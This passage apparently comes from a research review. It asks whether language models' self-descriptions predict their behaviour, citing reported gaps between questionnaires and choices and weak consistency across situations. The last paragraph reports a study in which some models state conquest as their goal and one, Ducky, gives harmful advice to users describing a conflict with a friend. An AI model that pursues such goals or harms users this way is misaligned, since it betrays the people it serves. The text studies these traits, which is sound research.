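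A model's description of itself also predicts its behaviour poorly. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' questionnaire answers with their choices in 3,200 concrete situations, covering 20 patterns such as organisation, modesty and financial risk. The two measures differed by 22.7 percentage points on average, and by at least 40 in a fifth of cases. The gap was largest for rash behaviour under negative emotions, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than their choices suggested.

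The choices were consistent within one kind of situation. When the researchers split the situations in half, the profiles from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.93. But profiles for different kinds of situation, such as deciding for oneself, advising a user and carrying out a task, had an average correlation of only 0.76, and one pair had a correlation of 0.37. A persona, in the sense of a single set of dispositions that holds in every situation, is therefore at best an approximation.

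For Acaciawl and Quanquer, *Behavioral Couplings* measured the model's self-descriptions by asking about its favourite tree or its ultimate goal. A model that gives conquest as its goal may not act on it when carrying out a task. The result for Ducky is more convincing because the model actually gave the harmful advice, but the paper tested this only in replies to users who described problems with a friend.
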